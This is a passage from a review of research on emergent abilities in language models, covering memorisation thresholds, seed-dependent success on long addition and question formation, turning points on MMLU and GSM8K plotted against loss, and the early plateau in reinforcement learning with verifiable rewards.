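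Gu and colleagues describe the best final allocation, but not how or how quickly training reaches it. Dong (2026) makes this objection in *The Kinetics of Training* and also reports a threshold in the data mixture. He continued training small models on text mixed with repeated sequences, to encourage the copying skill that induction heads provide. None of the 12 runs below a certain share of repeated sequences developed the skill, while all 10 runs above it did. He also reports that too much prior training on plain text can prevent the skill from forming, so the order of the data may matter as well as the proportions. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and his experiments tested how circuits form rather than how models memorise facts.

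### Why recall of real facts looks smoother

Invented biographies all appear equally often in the training data, so they all have the same critical size. Real facts vary in how often they appear, so their critical sizes vary too. The capital of France appears thousands of times in almost every model's training data, and the employer of a minor official perhaps once.

Smith and colleagues tested 16 released models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, by asking each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system checked the titles, authors and other details. The quality of recall followed an S-curve:

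quality = σ(A·log₁₀ p + B·log₁₀ S + C)

Here p is again the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and A, B and C are fitted constants. The formula explained 60 percent of the variation across all 16 models and 74 to 94 percent within single families. In three of the four families, quality rose gradually, by about 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each tenfold increase in parameters, rather than jumping from near zero to 80 percent.

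The average can rise smoothly even if each fact has its own threshold. Smith and colleagues assume in their derivation that a model recalls a fact once that fact's signal exceeds the interference from all the others. Larger models have less interference, so they pass the thresholds for rarer facts, and the total recalled rises steadily, as in the quantization model. The smallest models mostly produced invented references in a standard format, and Smith and colleagues think these models' capacity for this kind of fact may be effectively zero.

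*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes thresholds in the frequency of real facts. A model's accuracy in reproducing bibliographic records rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, and above 1,248 citations the model reproduced the records almost verbatim. This is a threshold only in a loose sense, because accuracy rose gradually and levelled off around that number.

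### Estimating a threshold from small models

Gu and colleagues tested their power law on facts from Wikipedia, using existing language models. They used an entity's popularity as a proxy for its frequency in the training text, and found the popularity above which each model answered questions reliably. This threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, as predicted. An additional fit in the appendix covers 30 models.

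The result is useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence for a jump, because a smooth curve can produce the same pattern. On Smith and colleagues' smooth curve, quality stays fixed when A·log₁₀ p + B·log₁₀ S is constant. S is then proportional to p^(−A/B), so the popularity required to reach any chosen cutoff falls with size as a power law. The evidence that individual facts have an abrupt threshold comes from the controlled biographies.

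The biography results complicate the common practice of choosing training data with small models. A developer who tried two different collections of biographies on a 70-million-parameter model, each at a 0.2 share of the training data, would find that the model memorised almost nothing from either, and could not tell which was better for a large model. A data mix that suits a large model may look wasteful in a small one. Testing more models below the threshold, or training them for longer, would not help.

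But a developer can also vary the frequency, raising it until each of several small models starts to learn. The developer can then fit the power law to the critical frequencies found at each size and extrapolate to larger models. With the constants used above, the critical frequency for a model 100 times larger would be about 500 times lower. This forecast is sensitive to the exponent, which is 1.348 here. An exponent of 1.25 would give a factor of about 320, and 1.45 would give about 790. An error of that size could change whether a rare fact is predicted to fall above or below the threshold.

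The method also requires knowing how often the training text contains passages that help a model learn the ability. Mentions of a person are easy to count, but it is much harder to count the passages that help a model follow an argument or write a program, and harder still to say how much capacity these abilities need. The result therefore shows that a threshold can be predictable even when scores below it carry no information, but the method works only for abilities whose frequency in the training text one can measure and control.

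### The four questions for memorised facts

The jump in memorised biographies also appears in the validation loss, a continuous metric. With smaller steps in the share of biographies in the training data, the memorisation curve bends sharply and then climbs steeply. The largest model in the sweep over model size has 410 million parameters.

There is a detailed theory of why the threshold exists, but no one has matched the threshold to the appearance of a particular circuit. Huang and colleagues found the internal features that their two tasks require, and these were more fully developed in larger models and at higher frequencies. But those tasks involved learning rules, and models may store facts quite differently.

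Changing the mixing share, the number of people or the wording of the biographies moves the result in the direction the theory predicts. Because these experiments change the training data directly, they are strong evidence that frequency matters. They do not distinguish a shortage of capacity from interference between updates, because a higher frequency would help with both.

Gu and colleagues repeated their 70-million-parameter series with three seeds. Three runs per setting are too few to show whether every network near the threshold learns some of the biographies or a few learn many and the others learn almost none.

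## Adding longer numbers: the same model size can fail or succeed

An average score can hide a split between runs that learn a skill and runs that don't. Finding one takes many training runs at the same size, which is practical only with small networks. For *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of more than a dozen sizes to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many of these sizes, the runs split into clear successes and clear failures. The researchers revised the paper in 2026 and renamed it *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

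### Sums longer than any in training

Length generalisation is the ability to handle inputs longer than those in the training data. Transformers are usually bad at it, but two changes to how sums are written help a great deal. In the format that Zhao and colleagues use, 34 + 28 becomes "a0 3 a1 4 + a0 2 a1 8", and the answer is "a1 2 a0 6". The labels a0 and a1 mark the columns, so the network can match the digits in each column. The answer starts with the units, so each digit depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry from the column before.

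Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, had combined these changes and trained a network of 25 million parameters on sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98 percent of 100-digit sums right. The other runs varied widely, although all ten had almost no training loss and made no errors on sums of the lengths they had trained on. The researchers also tested three sets of starting weights, each with five orderings of the training data. Both the weights and the ordering affected the result, though some starting weights did well with every ordering.

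Excluding two runs that scored near zero, more than 90 percent of the wrong answers to the 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit. As with GPT-3's sums, exact match could magnify small differences in accuracy per digit, in this case between runs of the same size. If errors are independent and five networks get 85, 90, 95, 99 and 99.9 percent of digits right, their exact-match scores on 40-digit answers will be 0.2, 1.5, 13, 67 and 96 percent. A histogram of many such networks could show one cluster near zero and another near 100 percent, even if their accuracy per digit varied continuously.

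### Two clusters at one size

Zhao and colleagues trained their networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. In one series, the networks had six layers and from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer. In the other, they had eight heads per layer and from 1 to 12 layers. Runs of the same size differed only in the seed.

The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, the exact-match scores formed one cluster near the bottom of the scale and another near the top. To check whether exact match had created the clusters, the researchers also used a continuous error score:

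error = average over all test sums of the largest −ln p_i in the answer

Here p_i is the probability that the network assigns to the correct i-th token of the answer. The score uses the largest loss because averaging over the tokens can hide a mistake. If a network assigns a probability of 0.999 to 39 of the correct digits in a 40-digit answer and 0.01 to the other, its average loss per digit is 0.12, which looks nearly perfect, but its largest loss is 4.6.

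The runs still formed two clusters under this score, and they did so again when the researchers used the lowest probability in each answer instead of the largest loss. Neither score multiplies probabilities across 40 digits, so the p^L effect can't explain the split. On a second task, counting from one number to another, the failures were more spread out under the continuous score, so exact match had probably made the clusters look tidier than they were.

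### What a single series of runs would show

Most published scaling curves have one run per size. Zhao and colleagues made similar curves by choosing one seed number per curve and plotting its result at every size. Some curves rose abruptly and others rose almost in a straight line, although the data and training settings were the same. The researchers picked the most extreme curves, so the contrast is larger than it would be between two typical seeds. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

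Suppose the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent, and a failed run scores 0 while a successful one scores 100. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 34 percent chance (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9) of seeing scores of 0, 0, 100 and 100, in that order.

| Result across the four sizes | Probability (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Jump at the second size | 15% |
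| Jump at the third size | 34% |
| Jump at the fourth size | 23% |
| A larger network fails after a smaller one succeeds | 25% |
| All fail or all succeed | 4% |

So the researcher has a 71 percent chance of seeing one clean jump, and the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. With many runs per size, the mean score would rise steadily from 10 to 30, 60 and 90. The most common score would still jump from 0 to 100 between the second and third sizes, because success becomes more likely than failure there.

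The addition results followed this pattern over most of the range. The most common score rose sharply at a particular size, while the share of runs that scored above 20 percent and the average score of those runs both increased gradually.

The chance of success doesn't always rise with size. In the counting experiment, which used 250 seeds per size, making four-layer networks wider first lowered the chance of success and then raised it. The average score of the successful runs improved throughout. A benchmark score that gets worse in larger models could therefore reflect a lower chance of learning the skill, even if the larger models that do learn it are better at it than the smaller ones that do. Zhou and colleagues found that the results of networks with 268 million parameters varied about as much as those of networks with 25 million, though they were testing a much larger increase in length.

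### A minimum size well below the typical one

In the addition experiment, highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks reached three layers in one series, or two heads per layer in the other. The successful and failed runs formed two clusters that were far apart as soon as both existed. Zhao and colleagues did not find that the failed runs improved gradually until some separated from the rest.

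The researchers interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone with a single run per size would probably overestimate it. If a network has a 10 percent chance of success, three runs will all fail 73 percent of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

In a plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the researchers write that the switch "isn't really sudden at all". That claim is too strong for their results, because success went from absent or very rare to fairly common between neighbouring model sizes, and the gradual change came after that threshold.

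Minimum capacity also can't be a fixed number of parameters. By the usual approximation (12 × layers × width²), a network with two layers of eight heads each has about 6 million parameters and is below the threshold, while one with six layers of two heads each has only about 1 million and sometimes succeeds. The number of layers evidently matters separately from the number of parameters. The counting experiment supports this, because no one-layer network, however wide, could count further than it had in training.

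Even if all 200 runs at a given size fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. The networks also trained for a fixed 30,000 steps. They had stopped improving on the training lengths by then, but their performance on longer sums might still have changed with more training.

### Forming questions

Sums of up to 35 digits don't completely determine what a network should do with 40 digits, so different training runs can fit the same data in different ways. This is easier to see in a grammar task, where researchers know two of the rules that a network might learn.

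The network has to turn a statement into a question. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct, hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler, linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions use only sentences where both rules give the same answer. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent and one that follows the linear rule scores 0.

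*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) had already reported large differences between seeds on this task. One type of recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, got the first word of the question right between 17 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the seed.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) showed how training data affects which rule a transformer learns. The networks also practised copying statements, some of which had a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing. Without such sentences, none of 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. With a mixture of sentence types, every run that stabilized ended at 0 or 100 percent, but other runs kept switching between the rules during training. The two clusters therefore describe stable networks, and an unstable run measured at one point in training can fall anywhere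 between them.

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks with different random seeds in each setting on the same task. When 90 percent of the copied sentences were of the kind that encourages the hierarchical rule, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored 0. A researcher who trained one network of each size could therefore see the score fall from around 70 percent to 0, even though the larger networks were much more likely to learn the correct rule perfectly.

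The researchers also varied the share of sentences that encourage the hierarchical rule. The mean score jumped from near 0 to about 80 percent when that share reached 10 percent. Here the chance of success itself rose steeply, so gradual changes in probability do not explain every jump. Some runs still learned the linear rule even when all the copied sentences encouraged the hierarchical one.

### Exam questions in larger models

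To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, an open family of language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They lacked the resources to pretrain such models many times, so they started from copies of the released models. In each copy, they reset to random values the weights of the last attention layer and the output head, which turns the final vector into token probabilities. They then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the training set for MMLU, the 57-subject exam.

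The questions made up 5 percent, 10 percent or more than 20 percent of the mixture. At 10 percent, copies of the smaller model formed distinct clusters on the MMLU test. Clusters also appeared in the loss on the correct answer, including some that did not show in accuracy, particularly among the weak models trained on the 5 percent mixture. A dip test, which measures how badly a single-peaked distribution fits the data, gave a p-value below 0.001, so a single cluster would very rarely produce such a split by chance.

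The training losses formed one smooth, symmetrical cluster across 80 seeds. A developer who looked only at training loss would have had no reason to expect some models to do much better on the exam than others.

The experiment shows that seeds can matter in a model of practical size, but it differs greatly from repeated pretraining. All copies began with the same knowledge in the layers that were not replaced, and training had to repair their damaged output. This setup might make the copies more alike than models pretrained separately, or it might create an unusual obstacle that only some copies overcome. The split may also reflect differences in the ability to answer in the required multiple-choice format more than in knowledge of the subjects. A later section considers other explanations for jumps on MMLU.

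The comparison between the two sizes is even weaker, because the smaller models went through their data twice and the larger ones five times, and an appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture for the larger model instead of 80. The evidence that the chance of success increases gradually with model size therefore comes from the small networks.

### Models pretrained on ordinary text

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same effect in ordinary pretraining, using ten separately pretrained versions of each of the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One prompt repeats a series of numbers and stops before the last, which the model has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten versions succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models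 learned the skill earlier on average.

In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy already had much of what it needed to add the numbers, but its heads were attending to the wrong tokens.

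These results suggest how sudden jumps during training could produce a gradual trend across model sizes. Suppose a small network has the same chance of learning a skill at every step, and a 10 percent chance of learning it during a whole run. A larger network that gets ten times as many chances in a run of the same length has a 65 percent chance. Each successful run still jumps once, at a random moment, but the share of trained models with the skill rises smoothly with size. In this case, more training would help the runs that had failed. It might not help a network that had settled into the wrong grammatical rule.

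Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt per skill. The jumps came at different times for different prompts, so a score averaged over many prompts would look smoother. At 410 million parameters, only seven of the ten versions could copy every string in a larger set.

Ordinary benchmarks also hide much of this variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the same 50 models on several multiple-choice tests and found that average accuracy was similar across seeds. The only two outliers were runs in which the loss had spiked during training. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models apparently got different questions right and ended up with similar totals. If success on a benchmark depended on a single skill that some models lacked, the average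 scores should have split into high and low groups.

There is little evidence from models with more than a billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds differed widely in benchmark accuracy, even when only the starting weights varied. HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, was an exception. But wide variation alone does not show that the results fall into two clusters.

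For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9 percent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25, with a standard deviation of half a point. These runs probably stopped too early to show whether a jump in the score depends on the seed. The only model the researchers trained for much longer, with 13 billion parameters, jumped at around 800 billion tokens. No one has published a comparison of many seeds at the size of the largest commercial models.

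### Reading a plot with one run per size

A flat stretch on such a plot is weak evidence that small models can't learn a skill, because some of them might have learned it with another random seed. The size at which the curve rises could be the minimum size needed to learn the skill, the size at which success becomes likely, or the first size at which the researchers got a lucky seed. One early success also doesn't show that models of that size usually succeed.

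A few extra seeds give only a rough estimate of the chance that a run succeeds. If the true chance is 60 percent, three runs will all succeed or all fail 28 percent of the time. With 20 runs, the standard error of the estimated chance is still 11 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 3.5. Reporting the share of successful runs and their average score separately is also more informative than combining them into one mean.

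Researchers rarely have the budget for this. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which studies training models on artificial languages before ordinary text, bases its main results on one run per setting. The researchers checked one setting at 3 billion parameters with three seeds. The average benchmark score of the ordinary models varied by half a point, but the method's effect on BLiMP, the grammar test, ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. One run may therefore be enough to measure a broad average but not a particular skill.

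A developer who will train only one very large model wants to know how likely that model is to acquire the skill. The developer could estimate this from small models if the probability changed predictably with size, but the counting experiment shows that it can fall before it rises.

### The four questions for longer addition

The two clusters remain when the researchers score the answers by loss. The model sizes are more closely spaced than in most language model families, but going from two layers to three still increases the number of layers by 50%.

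Zhao and colleagues compared their networks' scores but not the networks' circuits, so it is unclear what the successful networks compute differently. Baherwani and colleagues did identify attention patterns, but on other tasks.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the column labels, every version of the network failed to generalise to longer sums, which suggests that finding the right pair of digits is a major obstacle. Baherwani and colleagues intervened more directly, using an artificial task in which each output depends on a few scattered bits. Networks that they steered towards the right bits learned one version of the task in under 1,000 steps, while ordinary networks made almost no progress on it in 10,000.

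The main strength of the addition study is its repeated runs, which show that the outcome at a given model size can depend on the random seed. However, its largest network has only about 40 million parameters.

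## Exams and word problems: the contested capabilities

Researchers can check whether a network has learned the rule for adding long numbers or forming a question because they can write that rule down, but nobody can write down a rule for passing a law exam. The dispute over broader capabilities like this one mostly concerns two tests, MMLU and GSM8K, which *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) treats as the standard examples of emergence. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems with free-form answers.

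Models usually attempt GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting. The solved examples in the prompt show their intermediate steps, so the model also writes out steps before answering. In a word problem from *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training an open model with 65 billion parameters, Becky buys 20 apples at 45 cents each with $1 off the total, and Kelly buys 20 at 50 cents each with 10 percent off. To compare the totals, the model would first work out that Becky paid $8 and Kelly $9.

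### The falling size threshold

Chinchilla's scores on MMLU rose at a quarter of the size that Gopher needed. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model later outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering. In their own experiments, models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters scored above chance after enough training. The threshold therefore can't be a fixed number of parameters.

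Leaked test questions may explain part of the fall in the threshold. Both tests date from 2021, so later training data may include their questions, and a model trained on the answers needs less skill to pass. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found contamination levels of 1 to 45 percent across widely used benchmarks. Nobody has worked out how much contamination lowered the threshold.

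### Plotting scores against loss

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same architecture on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. They tested a saved copy of each of these three models about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each for a planned total of 33 to 500 billion tokens.

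On eight of the twelve tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, the three long runs scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores gradually rose. The 28 smaller models stayed close to the level of guessing throughout. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss, but on most tests they did not when the scores were plotted against compute.

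The choice of axis matters because many combinations of size and data give the same loss. The scaling law from the first section illustrates this. Its constants come from different text, so its losses are not comparable with Du and colleagues' loss of 2.2. The table uses the common approximation that compute is six times parameters times tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens needed for a loss of 2.2 | Compute (FLOP) |
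|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 39 billion | 7.5 × 10²¹ |
| 6 billion | 106 billion | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| 1.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 300 million | Never reaches it | – |

If a skill appears at exactly this loss and a developer trains every model on 50 billion tokens, only the largest model will have the skill. With 2 trillion tokens, the three largest will. A graph of the skill against model size would show a different threshold in each case, even though the skill depends on loss in the same way.

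Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This definition explains why smaller models could match larger ones, but it no longer distinguishes a change during training from a difference between finished models. It also works only within one data mixture because, as they acknowledge, losses on different text or with different tokenizers are not directly comparable. Another developer therefore could not expect the same rise at a loss of 2.2.

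Loss doesn't always determine the score. Du and colleagues cite work by Shin and colleagues in which a lower loss did not always mean better few-shot results when the training text changed. Even with the same text, the retrained copies of Qwen2.5 split into clusters by MMLU score, while their training losses formed a single group. For the four contested tests, the claim that model size doesn't matter at equal loss rests on only three long training runs.

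### The turning point under continuous metrics

Du and colleagues also rescored their saved copies on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability that the model assigned to the correct option and a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all four options. Both showed a turning point, as accuracy had.

A model's Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a four-option exam, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average error of 1.5. If it spreads its probability equally over the four options, its error falls to 0.75, even though it still ignores the question. Only an error below 0.75 shows that the model is telling right answers from wrong ones. In Du and colleagues' runs, the Brier score improved before the threshold but was still no better than this baseline.

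Du and colleagues raise the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring of LaMDA, where jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suppose that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth curves would partly show models becoming less confident in wrong answers.

MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a score near 25 percent is about 0.4 points, and even a score of 26 percent would be distinguishable from guessing. The flat stretch in MMLU scores is therefore not just the result of a small test.

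Du and colleagues scored GSM8K's 1,319 problems only by exact match, which can hide early progress, as with GPT-3's sums. A model that gets each of five steps right 20 percent of the time would solve fewer than one of the 1,319 problems on average. The scoring could therefore account for most of the flat stretch on GSM8K, and the metric explanation is much stronger there than for MMLU.

### What a bend can show

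Du and colleagues describe the curve with a simple formula, in which guessing counts as 0:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f is a function that increases as the loss falls. Changing the horizontal axis from loss to tokens would leave the flat part flat but could make the climb look much steeper or gentler. The graph is therefore better evidence that improvement starts at a certain point than that the improvement is sudden.

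A bend like this doesn't show that the network has changed its algorithm. Du and colleagues suggest a connection with grokking, since a model might fully learn one pattern while still predicting most text imperfectly, but they did not examine the networks' internals. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the case for emergence is most convincing when a compact internal mechanism explains an ability and changing that mechanism changes the behaviour. They report that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against this stricter standard.

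A gradual rise in the overall score can also hide abrupt changes on individual questions. *LLM360 K2* tracked individual word problems through 120 saved copies of the model, in six groups of 20. The model began to solve some problems late in training, and solved others for a while before losing the ability. Some of these changes may be noise, because searching a large set of questions for late improvement will turn up examples by chance. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 percent in the last 30 saved copies of billion-parameter models.

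### Knowing the answer but not the format

Answering an MMLU question by letter requires a model to recall the relevant fact, compare the options and match its choice to the right letter. A small model might recall the fact but fail at the other steps. If so, the rise in scores would mark the point where the model learns to handle the multiple-choice format, and its factual recall could have been improving steadily before then.

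Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether indirect questions hurt weaker models' performance more. They tested the same knowledge directly and indirectly in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, the direct method compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, as BLiMP normally does. The indirect method showed the model both sentences and asked it to respond with 1 or 2. Models did better with the direct method, and the difference tended to be smaller for larger models. The results were similar when models had to predict the last word of a passage. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the ability to predict words also appeared earlier in training when it was tested directly.

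In two other tasks, Hu and Frank compared free answers with a choice from a list. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant in three of the four tasks, though the Pythia models mostly showed no such trend. The comparison with free answers is also hard to interpret, because a model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never produce it without one. Weak models would therefore show a large gap even if they had no hidden knowledge. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50 percent with both methods.

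*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measured when during training a model became able to give facts in different formats.

| Format | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence or filling a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Multiple choice with a negation | 868,000 |

Ordinary multiple choice took about 1.4 times as many steps as completing a sentence, so the format caused a fairly short delay. Negation took more than 12 times as many. The model could also answer open questions before it could handle multiple choice, so a list of options doesn't always make a question easier.

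Two of Du and colleagues' results suggest that format isn't the whole explanation. Their reading-comprehension test, RACE, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but scores on it improved from the start. They think RACE is easier because the article in the prompt contains the information the model needs. GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, yet its scores began to rise at about the same loss as MMLU's. Format may still have delayed the rise on MMLU, but Hu and Frank did not test this. To measure any delay, researchers could score the same saved copies on MMLU twice, once by the probability of the answer's letter and once by the probability of its full text.

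### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on MMLU with a continuous score:

score = −(1 − q)²

Here q is the correct option's share of the total probability on all the options. A higher score is better, and equal probabilities on four options give −0.56. The MMLU score still rose sharply above about 3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, which supports Du and colleagues' result with a different set of models. The rise also stayed sharp on a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, but it became smooth on Persian question-answering.

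Wu and Lo then sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by how well the models below the threshold did on them. On the easiest questions, performance first improved with compute, then got worse, then improved again. On the hardest questions, it got worse before it improved. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled out, and above it both groups improved. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in five BIG-Bench tasks.

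One suggestion is that hard questions contain a trap that slightly better models fall into. One question asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy", but small models on average gave it a probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. This fits the long delay for negated questions in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. But overlooking the negation doesn't explain why the models also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever".

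Hu and Frank's experiments provide better evidence for such traps. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. On problems like this, larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, while small models slightly preferred the correct one.

Wu and Lo suggest that the results on the easy questions reflect double descent, in which a network's errors on new data increase when it is just large enough to fit its training data and decrease again when it is larger. This explanation seems doubtful for language models because, as Du and colleagues note, they usually underfit their training text.

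The sorting could also produce both trends without any change in knowledge. Suppose small models share an arbitrary preference for option A, which grows stronger with scale and then fades. Questions whose answer is A will look easy, and performance on them will rise and then fall. The other questions will look hard, and performance on them will fall and then rise. If each letter is correct equally often, the average probability on the right answer will stay at 0.25 throughout. Shuffling the options and using an independent measure of difficulty, such as how often people get each question wrong, would help rule this out.

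Wu and Lo also used the two trends to make a forecast. They fitted a curve to each group using only models below the threshold, then extended both curves and averaged them. The averaged curve predicted the rise on MMLU, which an S-curve fitted to accuracy missed. However, they had used the complete results to find the threshold where the flat stretch ended. A developer who had trained only the smaller models would not have those results.

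### Examples in the prompt plus memory

Lu and colleagues, in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, argue that apparent reasoning may be in-context learning combined with memory. According to Niu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, its evidence includes a strong correlation between how well models solve a task from examples in the prompt and how well they handle new tasks after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. We would expect this correlation if instruction tuning gives models another way to use in-context learning, but better models could also be better at both for unrelated reasons.

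One of Niu and colleagues' tests shows how the combination might work. The prompt describes a hypothetical swap of capitals between Canada and Germany, and gives Canada's new capital as Berlin. The model has to complete the statement about Germany with "Ottawa", which doesn't appear in the prompt, so it must both follow the prompt's pattern and recall a fact from training.

Niu and colleagues ran six kinds of test on Pythia models of many sizes, including copies saved during training. The models could continue patterns made of random tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorised, but did worse when the tokens were rare. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning involves more than memory but isn't a general rule that works equally well on any symbols. Performance improved gradually and predictably on complex tasks. It appeared to jump on simple pattern tasks, though the copies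 may have been saved too far apart to show whether the change was sudden.

If in-context learning explains the rise on exams, it must involve more than the copying that induction heads perform. Those heads formed within the first 5 billion tokens of training in Olsson and colleagues' models, but Du and colleagues' smaller models were still close to guessing on MMLU after as many as 500 billion tokens. Function vector heads, which represent the task that the examples share, are a more plausible explanation, but nobody has shown that they develop when exam scores start to rise.

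Even if Lu and colleagues are right that the capability combines memory and pattern-following, they still need to explain when it appears. Both could improve steadily while models still fail a task that needs both, as in the multiplication examples for arithmetic and induction heads. To test this, researchers would have to measure memory and pattern-following separately in the same models that take the exam.

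### The four questions for exams and word problems

Performance on MMLU and C-Eval still shows a turning point under continuous metrics, and the evidence for MMLU comes from two separate sets of models. Whether this is also true of GSM8K is still open, because Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match.

None of these studies identified a circuit that appears as exam scores begin to rise. Changing the answer format can't show what caused the improvement, and neither can rescoring GPT-3's sums. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, which a later section covers, is closer to an intervention.

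Du and colleagues trained each of their three long-run models only once. Apart from the partly retrained Qwen2.5 models, there is little evidence on whether the point at which exam scores rise depends on the random seed.

| Capability | What survives metric correction | Proposed mechanism | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams | The turning point on MMLU and C-Eval | Connecting knowledge to the answer format, or learning to avoid tempting wrong answers | Score the same saved copies by letter and by full answer, with the options shuffled |
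| Word problems | Unknown, since Du and colleagues scored only final answers | Several steps that must all be right | Measure the probability of each correct step before and after the score starts to rise |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Unknown, for the same reason | Examples that show the form of the steps, combined with remembered facts and procedures | Measure each ingredient separately, then disable the heads that represent the task |
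| Following a task from examples | The jump in copying; complex tasks improve gradually | Induction heads for copying, function vector heads for few-shot tasks | Delay the function vector heads during training and see whether exam scores rise later |

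## Reinforcement learning on problems a model almost never solves

After pretraining, developers now train many models further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions and coding tasks. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it can learn only from answers it happens to produce. On problems it almost never solves, its score can stay near zero for hundreds of training steps and then rise to almost 100 percent.

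### Why a plateau comes first

A common method, GRPO, compares the answers to the same problem with each other. In the version that Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) use in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, each answer gets a weight:

weight = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with positive weights more probable and answers with negative weights less probable. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, its weight is 3.9 and the others get −0.26 each. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Only about 0.16 percent of groups contain a right answer when the model's success rate is 1 in 10,000, compared with about 81 percent when it is 10 percent.

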